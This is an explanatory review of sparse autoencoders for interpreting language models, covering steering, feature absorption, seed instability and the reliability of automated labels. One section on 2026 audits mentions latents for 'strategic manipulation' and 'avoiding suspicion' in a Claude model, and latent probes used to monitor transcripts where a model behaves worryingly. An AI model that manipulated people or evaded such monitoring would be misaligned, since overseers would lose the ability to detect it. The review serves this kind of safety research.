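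For four latents, Templeton and colleagues set out to show that the concept is present whenever the latent is active, which they call specificity. They had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, compare about 1,000 examples for each latent with the latent's description, and it rated the strongly activating examples as highly consistent with the description. The converse, coactivation, requires the latent to be active whenever the concept is present, and the team found it much harder to measure. As a basic check, they gave the model under study the opening of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Greek, Russian and Vietnamese. The Golden Gate Bridge latent was the most active latent in every language tested. For the other three latents, the evidence shows mainly that the concept is present when the latent is active.

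### Steering with latents

To test a latent's functional role, the team steered the model by "clamping" the latent, which means holding it at a chosen value while the model writes its answer. If the latent's current value is z and the chosen value is m, clamping adds (m − z) times the latent's direction to the activation. Nanda and colleagues made a similar change when they flipped an Othello disc.

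When researchers clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest value in ordinary text, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. A second latent, labelled "transit infrastructure", is active on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes. Clamping it to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have. The researchers had labelled both latents from texts that activated them, then clamped them in contexts where they were inactive, so the results could easily have contradicted the labels.

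But ten times the maximum is far outside anything the model normally encounters. An effect at that strength shows that later layers can respond to the direction in a way that fits the label, though it is weaker evidence about what the latent does at ordinary strength. The steering result also can't distinguish between similar labels, because mentioning a bridge fits both "transit infrastructure" and "ways of getting through or across something". The second might be the better description, since the transit latent is weakly active on instructions about which holes to pass a part through.

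Templeton and colleagues tested a latent for errors in code more strictly, by trying to prove their own description wrong. They first saw it respond to a misspelled variable name in Python. It also responded to similar bugs in two other programming languages but not to spelling mistakes in English prose, so it was not a general typo detector. It responded to division by zero too, so it was not limited to typos in code. Turning it up on correct code made the model invent an error message, and turning it down on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have produced without the bug. The latent therefore passes the functional half of the test in both directions, and the contrasting examples rule out the most obvious alternative labels. Templeton and colleagues do not claim that it covers all errors, and they suspect that other latents represent other kinds.

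Removing a latent during an ordinary task avoids the problem of extreme values. When the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the five latents whose removal most reduced its preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" were labelled Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and Los Angeles Lakers. When the question was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect, as one would hope. This is some of the best evidence in the study that legible latents affect the model's output in the way their labels suggest, although the researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked.

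The example also shows that a latent's activity can be a poor guide to its importance. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California latent was 97th. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten whose removal mattered most. Someone who looked only at the most active latents would have found mostly legible ones and missed much of the computation.

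### GPT-4

Two weeks later, OpenAI published a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues had trained it on activations from five-sixths of the way through the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new method shows how GPT-4 thinks in human understandable concepts* lists latents for human flaws, price increases, logs from training AI models, and algebraic rings.

The evidence for these labels is mostly about when the latents are active. For the latent on flaws, OpenAI showed passages about software with "warts" and churches open to corruption. But another passage for the same latent contains an exclamation about the perfection of a visual image, so the label "perfection and its absence" seems to fit about as well. OpenAI wrote that many latents had no clear pattern, or were also active on things unrelated to their apparent concept, and that it lacked good ways to check interpretations.

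In the much smaller model GPT-2, Gao and colleagues measured how widely the effects of removing a latent spread across the model's possible next words. On a scale from 0 to 100%, removing one latent scored between 10% and 14%, compared with 60% for removing one entry of the raw activation. Latents therefore generally have fairly narrow effects, and this result doesn't depend on anyone picking attractive examples. But a narrow effect isn't necessarily legible, so the result is better evidence that latents are useful units than that they are human concepts.

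### Shared languages and planned rhymes

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to trace how such units work together in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE rebuilds activations, whereas a transcoder learns to reproduce the output of the model's neurons using sparsely active latents. This one had 30 million latents across all layers. They used it to draw a graph of which latents influence which others on a given prompt, then tested the graph by changing the latents in the original model. They got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

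In one of their examples, the researchers prompted the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs had a similar structure in all three languages, and 20 of the 27 latents they had grouped as multilingual were active on all three prompts. When they suppressed the latents for "opposite" and switched on latents for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in the language of each prompt. Similarly, when they replaced the latents for smallness with ones for heat, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.

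This satisfies both halves of the test for the relation "being the opposite of", which doesn't depend on the words of any one language. The main weakness is again that the intervention had to be strong, with the synonym latents at about four times their normal activity before the answer changed.

To see how common this sharing is, Lindsey and colleagues also compared the latents active on paragraphs about many topics with those active on their translations. They divided the number of latents active in both versions by the number active in either, and used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while latents near the start and end were mostly specific to one language. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese. The shared latents still tend to be more directly connected to English output words than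 to words in other languages.

The finding about rhymes is more surprising, because language models write one word at a time and could choose a rhyme only at the end of the line. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" latents there changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. Switching on latents for "green" in a poem about moonlight led to a line about a meadow's "verdant green". When the researchers switched on latents for a chosen word in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

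Freiesleben's first condition does not quite fit this case, because the word "rabbit" is not in the input when its latents become active. Their effect on the model's output shows that they represent a planned word. Steering works only at the line break, where the latents are active, so it is unlikely that the researchers were just forcing a word into the text. The researchers found planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have failed to capture the plan.

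### Audits in 2026

By then, the early excitement about dictionaries had faded. According to the explainer on Astral Codex Ten, different teams' dictionaries for the same model disagreed, latents were often vaguer than their labels, and detectors built from them generally did no better than simpler methods at tasks such as catching lies. SAEs still became a routine tool for studying models before release, alongside other methods.

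Anthropic trained an SAE at a layer about two-thirds of the way through a version of Claude Mythos Preview saved during the later stages of training. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods, lists latents labelled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The auditors found the latents that mattered by using gradients to estimate how much a small change in each one would alter the output. The model's system card, Anthropic's published safety report, has a section on the "dual role" of latents for "transgressive action". The blocking experiments described earlier are good evidence that such latents have a functional role, though not the one their labels suggest.

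According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), its researchers usually start from a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly and look for important latents that are active in it. They may then use those latents as probes to monitor other transcripts. The SAE still supplies the candidate latents, but the researchers choose where to look based on what concerns them. They also complain that a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of latent activations, and that many of the latents are "boring" because they track syntax or particular words.

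They propose averaging the activations over a whole turn of a conversation and training an SAE on the averages. In one test with the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the assistant was asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and wrongly answered 95. The most active latents of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the top latent of the averaged SAE was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged SAE's description of a turn 77% of the time. But when the judge had to use the latents to pick out the right turn from ten, it was correct 74% of the time with the averaged SAE and 95% with the ordinary one.

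These comparisons measure how well latents describe a text, so they are evidence about coactivation and not about functional role. They also show that researchers can change which concepts an SAE finds without changing the model. Averaging activations over a turn dilutes signals that are present on only a few words and keeps those that last, and the resulting latents are closer to what an auditor wants to know.

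## What sparse autoencoders favour and what they leave out

Training an SAE selects which features its dictionary will contain before anyone inspects the latents or picks examples. The reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty favour features that are common in the text, large in the activations, rarely active together and well described by straight lines. If legible features tend to have these properties, they will make up a larger share of the dictionary than of the model's features.

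### Common and large features

Suppose a feature appears in a fraction p of text fragments, always at strength s, along a direction perpendicular to all the others. Without a latent for it, the SAE's error goes up by s² each time the feature appears. With one, the SAE incurs a penalty of about λs instead. The latent therefore lowers the average loss by about

p(s² − λs).

With λ at 0.1, a latent for a feature of strength 2 that appears in 1% of fragments lowers the loss by 0.038. A latent for an equally common feature of strength 0.5 lowers it by only 0.002, so the weaker feature would have to be 19 times as common for its latent to lower the loss as much. For a feature of strength 0.05 or less, a latent would raise the loss, however common the feature is. Because the dictionary has a fixed number of entries, a feature whose latent would do little to lower the loss may not get one, even if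 the model's output depends heavily on that feature.

Templeton and colleagues found that the frequency of a chemical element, city, animal or food in text is a good predictor of whether an SAE learns it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ran a simulation with known features and found that a group of features twice as common as another received about 2.5 times as many latents. This bias towards common features probably favours legible ones to some extent, since people tend to have words for what they often write about, but it also favours punctuation and common word endings.

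How much of a layer's variation a feature accounts for is a poor guide to the feature's importance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on 32 binary inputs to output two features at once. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and each feature determined exactly one output, so the two were equally useful. But the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the layer before the output. With only the two directions of greatest variation in that layer kept, a network still got the easy feature right every time but did no better than chance on the hard one.

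Part of the gap between easy and hard features came from the order of learning, since training on the hard feature first narrowed it. Features present in 10% of examples also took up less of the variation than equally difficult ones present in 50%. One exception was a type of image network that represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

Lampinen and colleagues did not train SAEs, but their results imply fairly directly that a method that minimises squared error could leave out the hard feature with little increase in error. This bias doesn't necessarily favour legible features, because whether a sum is odd is easy to describe but hard for these networks to compute. If honesty is also hard to compute from text, the bias could hide the kind of human concept that Carlsmith's argument depends on.

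### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary has room for more specific features, so a feature with a single latent in a smaller SAE may have two or more narrower latents in a larger one. This is called feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give the example of "math" splitting into "algebra" and "geometry". In an SAE for Google's open model Gemma 2 2B, they found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Splitting is fairly harmless if all the narrower latents are easy to find, but it makes a count of legible latents hard to interpret, because the number of latents for the same concept can depend on the size of the dictionary.

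Feature absorption is harder to notice. A latent for a general feature is inactive in some cases it should cover, and a more specific latent represents that feature instead. In another Gemma SAE, one latent is active on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word is active instead. The "short" latent's direction only slightly resembles the direction a linear probe found for "starts with S", but it is about five times as strongly active, so it adds about as much along the probe's direction as the general latent would have. Removing it damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When the researchers removed only its component along the probe's direction, the rest of the latent had little effect on the spelling.

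This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present at strength 1 on the word "short". Two separate latents can rebuild the activation with values of 1 and 1, at a penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions can rebuild it just as well with a value of 1.41, at a penalty of 1.41λ. The general latent is still needed for "sand" and "seven", but the loss is lower if it is inactive on "short". The same reduction is possible whenever one feature implies another.

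Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their measure counts only clear-cut cases, so it probably underestimates how common absorption is. They studied only first letters, where the right answer is easy to check, but many human concepts imply others in the same way, as a forged invoice implies deception. A latent for deception could look right on all its most active examples yet stay inactive on forged invoices. Researchers would count it as a legible feature and miss the exceptions that an accurate description would have to list.

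Making an SAE's dictionary larger doesn't produce a final set of parts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these latents improved the smaller SAE, which shows that it had been missing information. They also trained SAEs on the directions in another SAE's dictionary and found that many latents break down into combinations of others. In an example that Chanin and colleagues cite, a latent for Einstein breaks down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". It is therefore unclear what to count as a feature when estimating what share of a model's features are legible.

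### The giraffe latent

A latent can also reflect how the data cluster more than how the model works. Imagine a network that draws any animal a user asks for. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty variables, such as furriness, size and tail length, and the next thirty turn those variables into a picture. The later layers don't use the concept "giraffe". Given the right values for the variables, they would draw a unicorn, even if the training data contained no unicorns.

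Now suppose someone trains an SAE on the activations in the later layers. Every animal has some size and some degree of furriness, so the fifty variables are active on almost every input, which the sparsity penalty discourages. If all fifty have strength 1 for a giraffe, a dictionary with one latent per variable incurs a penalty of 50λ. A single latent that points at the giraffe's position needs a value of √50, or about 7.1, so its penalty is about 7.1λ. Given enough entries, the dictionary will probably contain separate latents for giraffes, elephants and other animals, because each animal is rare in the data. A larger dictionary might also have a latent for fat giraffes.

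The giraffe latent would do well on both halves of Freiesleben's test. It is active when the user asks for a giraffe, and turning it up would move the fifty variables to a giraffe's settings, so the network would draw one. But it is a poor guide to how the later layers work, and someone who had only the list of animals would not expect the unicorn. A better test would be to change one variable at a time and check, for example, whether extra furriness has the same effect on every animal.

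The example probably exaggerates the problem for language models. They perform many different tasks but only a few at a time, so variables that are always active together in one task are inactive on most text. Dictionary space is also limited, so an SAE that has to cover law, cookery and computer code as well may not have room for a thousand animal entries when fifty would be enough. It is unclear how many latents in real dictionaries are like the giraffe latent.

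"Furry" and "giraffe" are equally human concepts, so the example gives no reason to think that models are full of alien variables. The worry is that a legible latent may reflect the world described in the text much more than how the model divides up that world.

### Curved structures

Some concepts vary along a scale or around a cycle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a study from Goodfire, examined days of the week, years, colours and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for each concept lay along a smooth, often curved shape, which the researchers call a manifold. The days of the week formed a loop. When the researchers moved activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed gradually, which suggests that the shape affects what the model does.

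An SAE can describe such a shape only with straight directions. On a circle of radius 1, four latents pointing up, down, left and right can rebuild every point. But a point halfway between "up" and "right" needs a value of 0.71 from each, for a penalty of 1.41λ. A latent aimed at that point would need a value of 1, for a penalty of λ, so adding latents around the circle lowers the loss. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports this effect in SAEs trained on a circle, although the reduction in loss was slight.

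Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama and found that all of them spread each shape over many partly redundant latents, far more than the number of dimensions the shape occupies. Most of the SAEs had latents for a calendar year's decade and others for its final digit, which were active every tenth year. Someone could label each of these latents correctly without realising that the model arranges years along a continuous curve.

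Cutting shapes into pieces could make a model look either more or less legible. "Wednesday" is easier to recognise than a loop in a space of thousands of dimensions, so the model may look more like a list of words than it is. But a piece of a curve can also look meaningless by itself, or be given a spurious label, even when the whole curve represents a familiar concept. To recover whole shapes, Bhalla and colleagues searched for groups of latents that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. They found shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one that nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. People can understand this one too, though it is a single example that the researchers chose to show.

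Block-sparse featurizers, introduced in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), may reduce the problem. They look for regions of several dimensions instead of single lines. Goodfire reports that they recover known shapes in artificial data much more faithfully than SAEs do. The study concerns visual concepts, so it is not yet clear how much such methods will help with language models.

### The part the dictionary can't rebuild

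An SAE's reconstruction x̂ never matches the activation x perfectly, and no latent accounts for the error x − x̂. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied this error in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The error was partly predictable from x, which random noise would not be. A linear function of x typically predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size. Another predicted about half of the error itself, ranging from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE.

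The researchers then separated the part of the error that a linear function can predict from the nonlinear remainder. The linear part shrank as dictionaries grew, which is consistent with larger dictionaries picking up features that smaller ones lack. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant for a given level of sparsity. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same text as smaller ones. Adding latents may therefore never eliminate the nonlinear error.

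An SAE's reconstruction error also affects the model's predictions, which get worse when the reconstructions replace the original activations. When Engels and colleagues added back either part of the error, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

There is little evidence that the nonlinear remainder contains alien concepts. Some of it may come from the SAE, whose own output predicted half of it in one case. The team also trained one new SAE on the linear part of the error and another on the nonlinear part. The nonlinear one left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear one. Its latents were only about five percentage points less interpretable, as measured by how well a language model could use their descriptions to predict when they would be active. The unexplained 59% has no latents to describe, so a survey of the share of latents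 that are legible leaves it out.

### Different seeds, different latents

The features an SAE learns depend partly on the random seed that sets its initial weights, which wouldn't happen if SAEs simply discovered a model's features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, and counted a feature as shared if the paired latents had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) For SAEs with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared.

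Smaller SAEs for a much smaller model, Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. Across nine seeds, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one SAE. Latents found with more seeds were more interpretable on average, but some of those found with only one had good descriptions. One was for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A concept missing from a published dictionary might therefore have had a latent if the SAE had been trained with another seed.

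Song and colleagues got a more encouraging result on Pythia 160M, an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 between matched latents, after choosing training settings that made it high. This average is not directly comparable to the 30% figure, because it can be high while many individual pairs fall below 0.7. Here too, similarity depended heavily on frequency, averaging 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequent.

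Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2, enough to estimate how likely each latent is to reappear. They call a latent stable if a similar one appears in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if one appears in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

| | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
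|---|---|---|
| Share of text fragments on which a latent is active | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Descriptions containing the word "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Descriptions containing the word "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |

Removing unstable latents also did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity. Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents to about 8%, where it levelled off.

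Studies disagree about which SAEs are most consistent. Song and colleagues got the best results with TopK, which sets a hard limit on the number of active latents, while Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable than the older sparsity penalty. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same, but their SAEs with the older penalty reconstructed activations less accurately. The studies may disagree because they used different measures and training settings.

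The model was the same in every run, so this instability comes from the dictionaries and does not show that the model lacks definite features. Suppose one SAE has latents along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another has them along (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). The two sets span the same space, but no cosine similarity between them is higher than 0.67, so with a threshold of 0.7 no latent in one set matches any in the other. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2, where the unstable latents from one seed spanned much the same region as those from another, although the individual directions differed. Bhalla and colleagues add that a curve can be covered with straight pieces in many equally good ways, and the seed may determine which one the SAE learns.

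These explanations may not cover every unstable latent. Even if they do, an individual unstable latent is a poor candidate for a part of the model, because another seed would have divided the same region differently. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

To make dictionaries more consistent, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several seeds, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from those most likely to reappear. After a little more training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. This method makes results easier to reproduce but adds another selection step. Automatic descriptions fit stable latents better than unstable ones, so a dictionary made of stable latents will tend to look more legible than an ordinary one.

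Consistency across seeds also can't show that a latent corresponds to something the model uses, as Song and colleagues point out. Every SAE in such a comparison minimises the same loss on the same text, so a giraffe latent could turn up with every seed even if the model doesn't use it. For the same reason, training more SAEs this way would reveal little about the features they all miss.

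## How features are given descriptions, and how the descriptions mislead

The latents in a dictionary come without labels. Someone has to work out that one responds to coffee and another to errors in code. A large dictionary has far too many latents for a research team to examine by hand, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. If that model tends to describe latents in familiar terms that don't quite fit, the dictionary will look more legible than it is.

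The method was first used on neurons. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (OpenAI, May 2023) used GPT-4 to describe each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 and to score the descriptions. Just over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8 out of 1, and most of the neurons these described were not very interesting. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether the neurons were active on all the texts that fit their descriptions and on no others. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how GPT-2 handled the concepts described.

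### From examples to a score

Labelling SAE latents works in much the same way. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, use a pipeline with four steps:

1. Run the model on a large body of text, in their case 10 million fragments, and record where each latent is active.
2. For each latent, collect 40 short passages on which it is active and mark the fragments that activate it. Many earlier pipelines took only the passages with the strongest activations.
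3. Show the passages to a language model, the explainer, and ask for a description of what they have in common.
4. Give the description and some new passages to another language model, the scorer, and test how well it can predict where the latent is active.

The third step costs about $200 per million latents. Its instructions ask for a short description, forbid lists of possible interpretations, and include the line "If the examples are uninformative, you don't need to mention them". An explainer that follows them tends to give one plausible description even for a latent that responds to several unrelated things, so the mistake has to be caught in scoring.

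There are three common scores:

- **Simulation.** The scorer predicts how active the latent is on each fragment. The score is the correlation between its predictions s and the true values a, which is Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) divided by √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(aᵢ − ā)²), where s̄ and ā are averages. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and around 0 if they are unrelated.
- **Detection.** The scorer reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the latent. The score is the share it gets right.
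- **Fuzzing.** The scorer reads passages with some fragments marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. The score is again the share it gets right.

These scores can differ widely for the same label. The label "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because the simulating model also had to predict which parts of a web address activate the latent. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate labels, and the ratings correlated most strongly with fuzzing scores (a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection). Typical labels scored about 0.75 on fuzzing and detection, compared with 0.51 for random labels and about 0.55 for labels of latents in an untrained SAE.

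### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

A label is too narrow if the latent is also active on text the label excludes, and too broad if the latent is inactive on some of the text the label covers. In a July 2024 post, the research group EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, and "the word 'stop'" is too broad.

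Paulo and colleagues describe a label that was too narrow because the explainer had seen only the latent's strongest examples. The explainer described the latent as responding to "the concept of a buffer", something that separates or protects one thing from another. But the latent also activates more weakly on "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, which a test that used only the strongest examples would have missed. The label scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, about as well as a typical label. Half of the test passages activate the latent, so if the scorer made no mistakes on the other half, a detection score of 0.74 means that it recognised only 48% of the activating passages.

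Passages from the whole range of activations produced a new label that mentioned both buffers and Buffy and scored 0.95 and 0.93 on the two tests. But this remedy can also make a label worse. For another latent, the strongest examples produced a label about food and leftovers that scored 0.89 on both tests, while examples from the whole range produced a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored barely above chance.

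Labels that are too broad are harder to catch, because the non-activating examples given to scorers are usually random passages. Suppose "stop" makes up one in 10,000 fragments of text. A hundred random passages of 32 fragments will contain it about 0.3 times on average. A scorer given the label "the word 'stop'" will therefore correctly reject nearly all of these passages and accept all the passages that do activate the latent. The label will score above 0.99 even if the latent does not activate on most uses of the word.

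Some evidence suggests that such labels are common. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an informal test in which language models turned some of the paper's labels into search patterns, which a computer can check exactly. About half of the labels were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports two examples from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes latents and their labels. One label described web development instructions, but texts written to fit it never activated the latent, which responds to code in the programming language Dart. The other described third-person singular verbs, but the latent responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

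### Latents with gaps

A latent may not activate on a text that fits its label because the label is too broad, or because the latent misses some cases it should detect, as the "starts with S" latent missed the word "short". Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, isolated the second problem by testing latents without using labels. For each latent, they showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activated it, with the activating words marked, and asked for new passages of the same kind. A latent's sensitivity is the share of ten new passages that activate it. In early trials they also gave the model the latent's label, but the new passages were then less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general.

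The test covered 2,061 latents from a million-latent SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, and 1,347 of them had labels that scored at least 0.9. Among these well-labelled latents, 82 (about 6%) were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Sensitivity correlated only weakly with the label's score (0.24).

GPT-4.1-mini might have written poor imitations, so the researchers compared the passages by eye without knowing where each one came from. They judged 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. The similar rates are good evidence that the failures come from the latents. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 for those with a million, as one would expect if absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow.

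Most well-labelled latents did well on this test, but it excluded many latents that might have done worse. The researchers started with 10,000 latents and dropped nearly four-fifths because they were active too rarely or became inactive when the passages were shortened. Latents that depend on a longer context are therefore mostly missing. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found latents that are active on a prompt but become inactive when it includes an extra adjective. The labels of these latents tended only weakly to score lower.

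### Testing Anthropic's claims on another model

Ronge and colleagues examined how reliable labels are in practice by testing two claims from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet: that SAEs produce interpretable latents, and that people can use these latents to steer a model. Claude's activations are not public, so they used Llama 3.1 8B, with public SAEs and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini.

Both claims held for some latents besides the coffee one. A latent labelled "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness" was active on words such as "grief" and "sorrow". When the researchers turned it up, the model's continuation of "The best thing that ever happened to me was" changed from "the day I met you" to "the day I lost my sight". Latents for hypothetical statements and for lists also behaved as their labels suggested.

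Other labels failed in the same way as "references to coffee", whose latent is also active on "coffin". A latent labelled as being about Morocco was also active on "morsel" and "morals". Turning it up made the model name Morocco instead of Algeria as a country in North Africa, which fits the label, but also made it continue "My day starts" with a passage about the morning. A latent labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was just as active on exposure in photography, and turning it down removed the word "exposure" from a passage about camera settings.

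All of these latents are legible, since people can easily understand a latent for the letters "coff" or the word "exposure". But the labels are misleading because they describe a meaning when the latent activates on a word or part of a word. This matters for Carlsmith's argument, which depends on models having the concept of honesty, not just a way of recognising the word. The explainer doesn't always make this mistake. It labelled one early-layer latent "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins". Whether it labels a "coff" latent correctly probably depends on whether the examples happen to include coffins.

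One latent was labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", which was both too broad and too narrow. The latent did not activate on the word "coffee" by itself, but it did activate on "cup of poison". It seems to respond mainly to what follows phrases such as "cup of" and "drank".

Labels were also a poor way to tell latents apart. More than 150 latents across the model's 32 layers had labels that mentioned coffee, and three of them had the same label, "references to coffee", but behaved differently. Layer 18 had five coffee latents. For each one, the researchers wrote ten terms to fit its label, such as "latte art" for the latent about café culture. The matching latent was the most active one for only two of the five lists, though the test somewhat disadvantages latents that depend on context, because the terms appeared on their own. Another latent was labelled as being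 about climate change but was active on about 97% of all text fragments, so it can't represent climate change.

Steering was fragile too. The table shows what happened when the researchers turned up three latents by different amounts.

| Label | Prompt | No steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mentions of tennis and related terms" | "My favorite sport is" | baseball | soccer at strength 1, tennis at 2 |
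| "references to the effects of coffee on health" | "My favorite drink is" | margarita | coffee at 5, tea and then coffee at 6 and 8 |
| "references to pigeons and airborne topics" | "An example for a bird is" | hummingbird | American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |

At strength 8, the second latent also began to damage the model's grammar, while some other latents had no visible effect below 10. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it had little effect. Ronge and colleagues report only one continuation for each setting, so some of the odd results, such as soccer, may be chance effects of weak steering. The pigeon result is harder to dismiss because the answer was the same at three strengths.

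We can't estimate the share of wrong labels from hand-picked failures, but these failures do show that nobody can tell from a label alone whether it is accurate. Ronge and colleagues conclude that safety work should focus on predicting how changing a latent affects the output. That is sensible advice for controlling a model, but it doesn't settle what the model represents.

### The same neuron in different datasets

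Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues warned of this kind of mistake in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), before anyone automated the labelling. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT and looked at the ten sentences from each dataset that activated a neuron most strongly. For neuron 221, the top questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia sentences described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who looked at only one dataset would have found a clear and convincing label for the neuron.

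Other neurons showed the same effect. Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons, but in only 14% of the random sets. On average, a neuron had about 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets of top examples for randomly chosen directions. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore not evidence that a direction is special to the model.

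The illusion arises partly because BERT puts similar sentences close together and the datasets occupy different regions of its activation space. Suppose activations have two entries. In one dataset, questions about songs are near (3, 5) and questions about maths are near (1, 5). In another, sentences about battles are near (3, −5) and sentences about biology are near (1, −5). The examples with the highest first entry are all about songs in the first dataset and all about battles in the second, although the entry represents neither topic. Overeager annotators probably also contributed, since some found nearly three times as many patterns per set as others.

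Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions with a consistent meaning. For about 2% of pairs of a neuron and a common word, far more than chance would produce, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four datasets as the neuron's activation rose. They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. Using one very varied collection of text also helps, as *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues, but the illusion can still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all come from one kind of text.

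### What better scoring has and hasn't fixed

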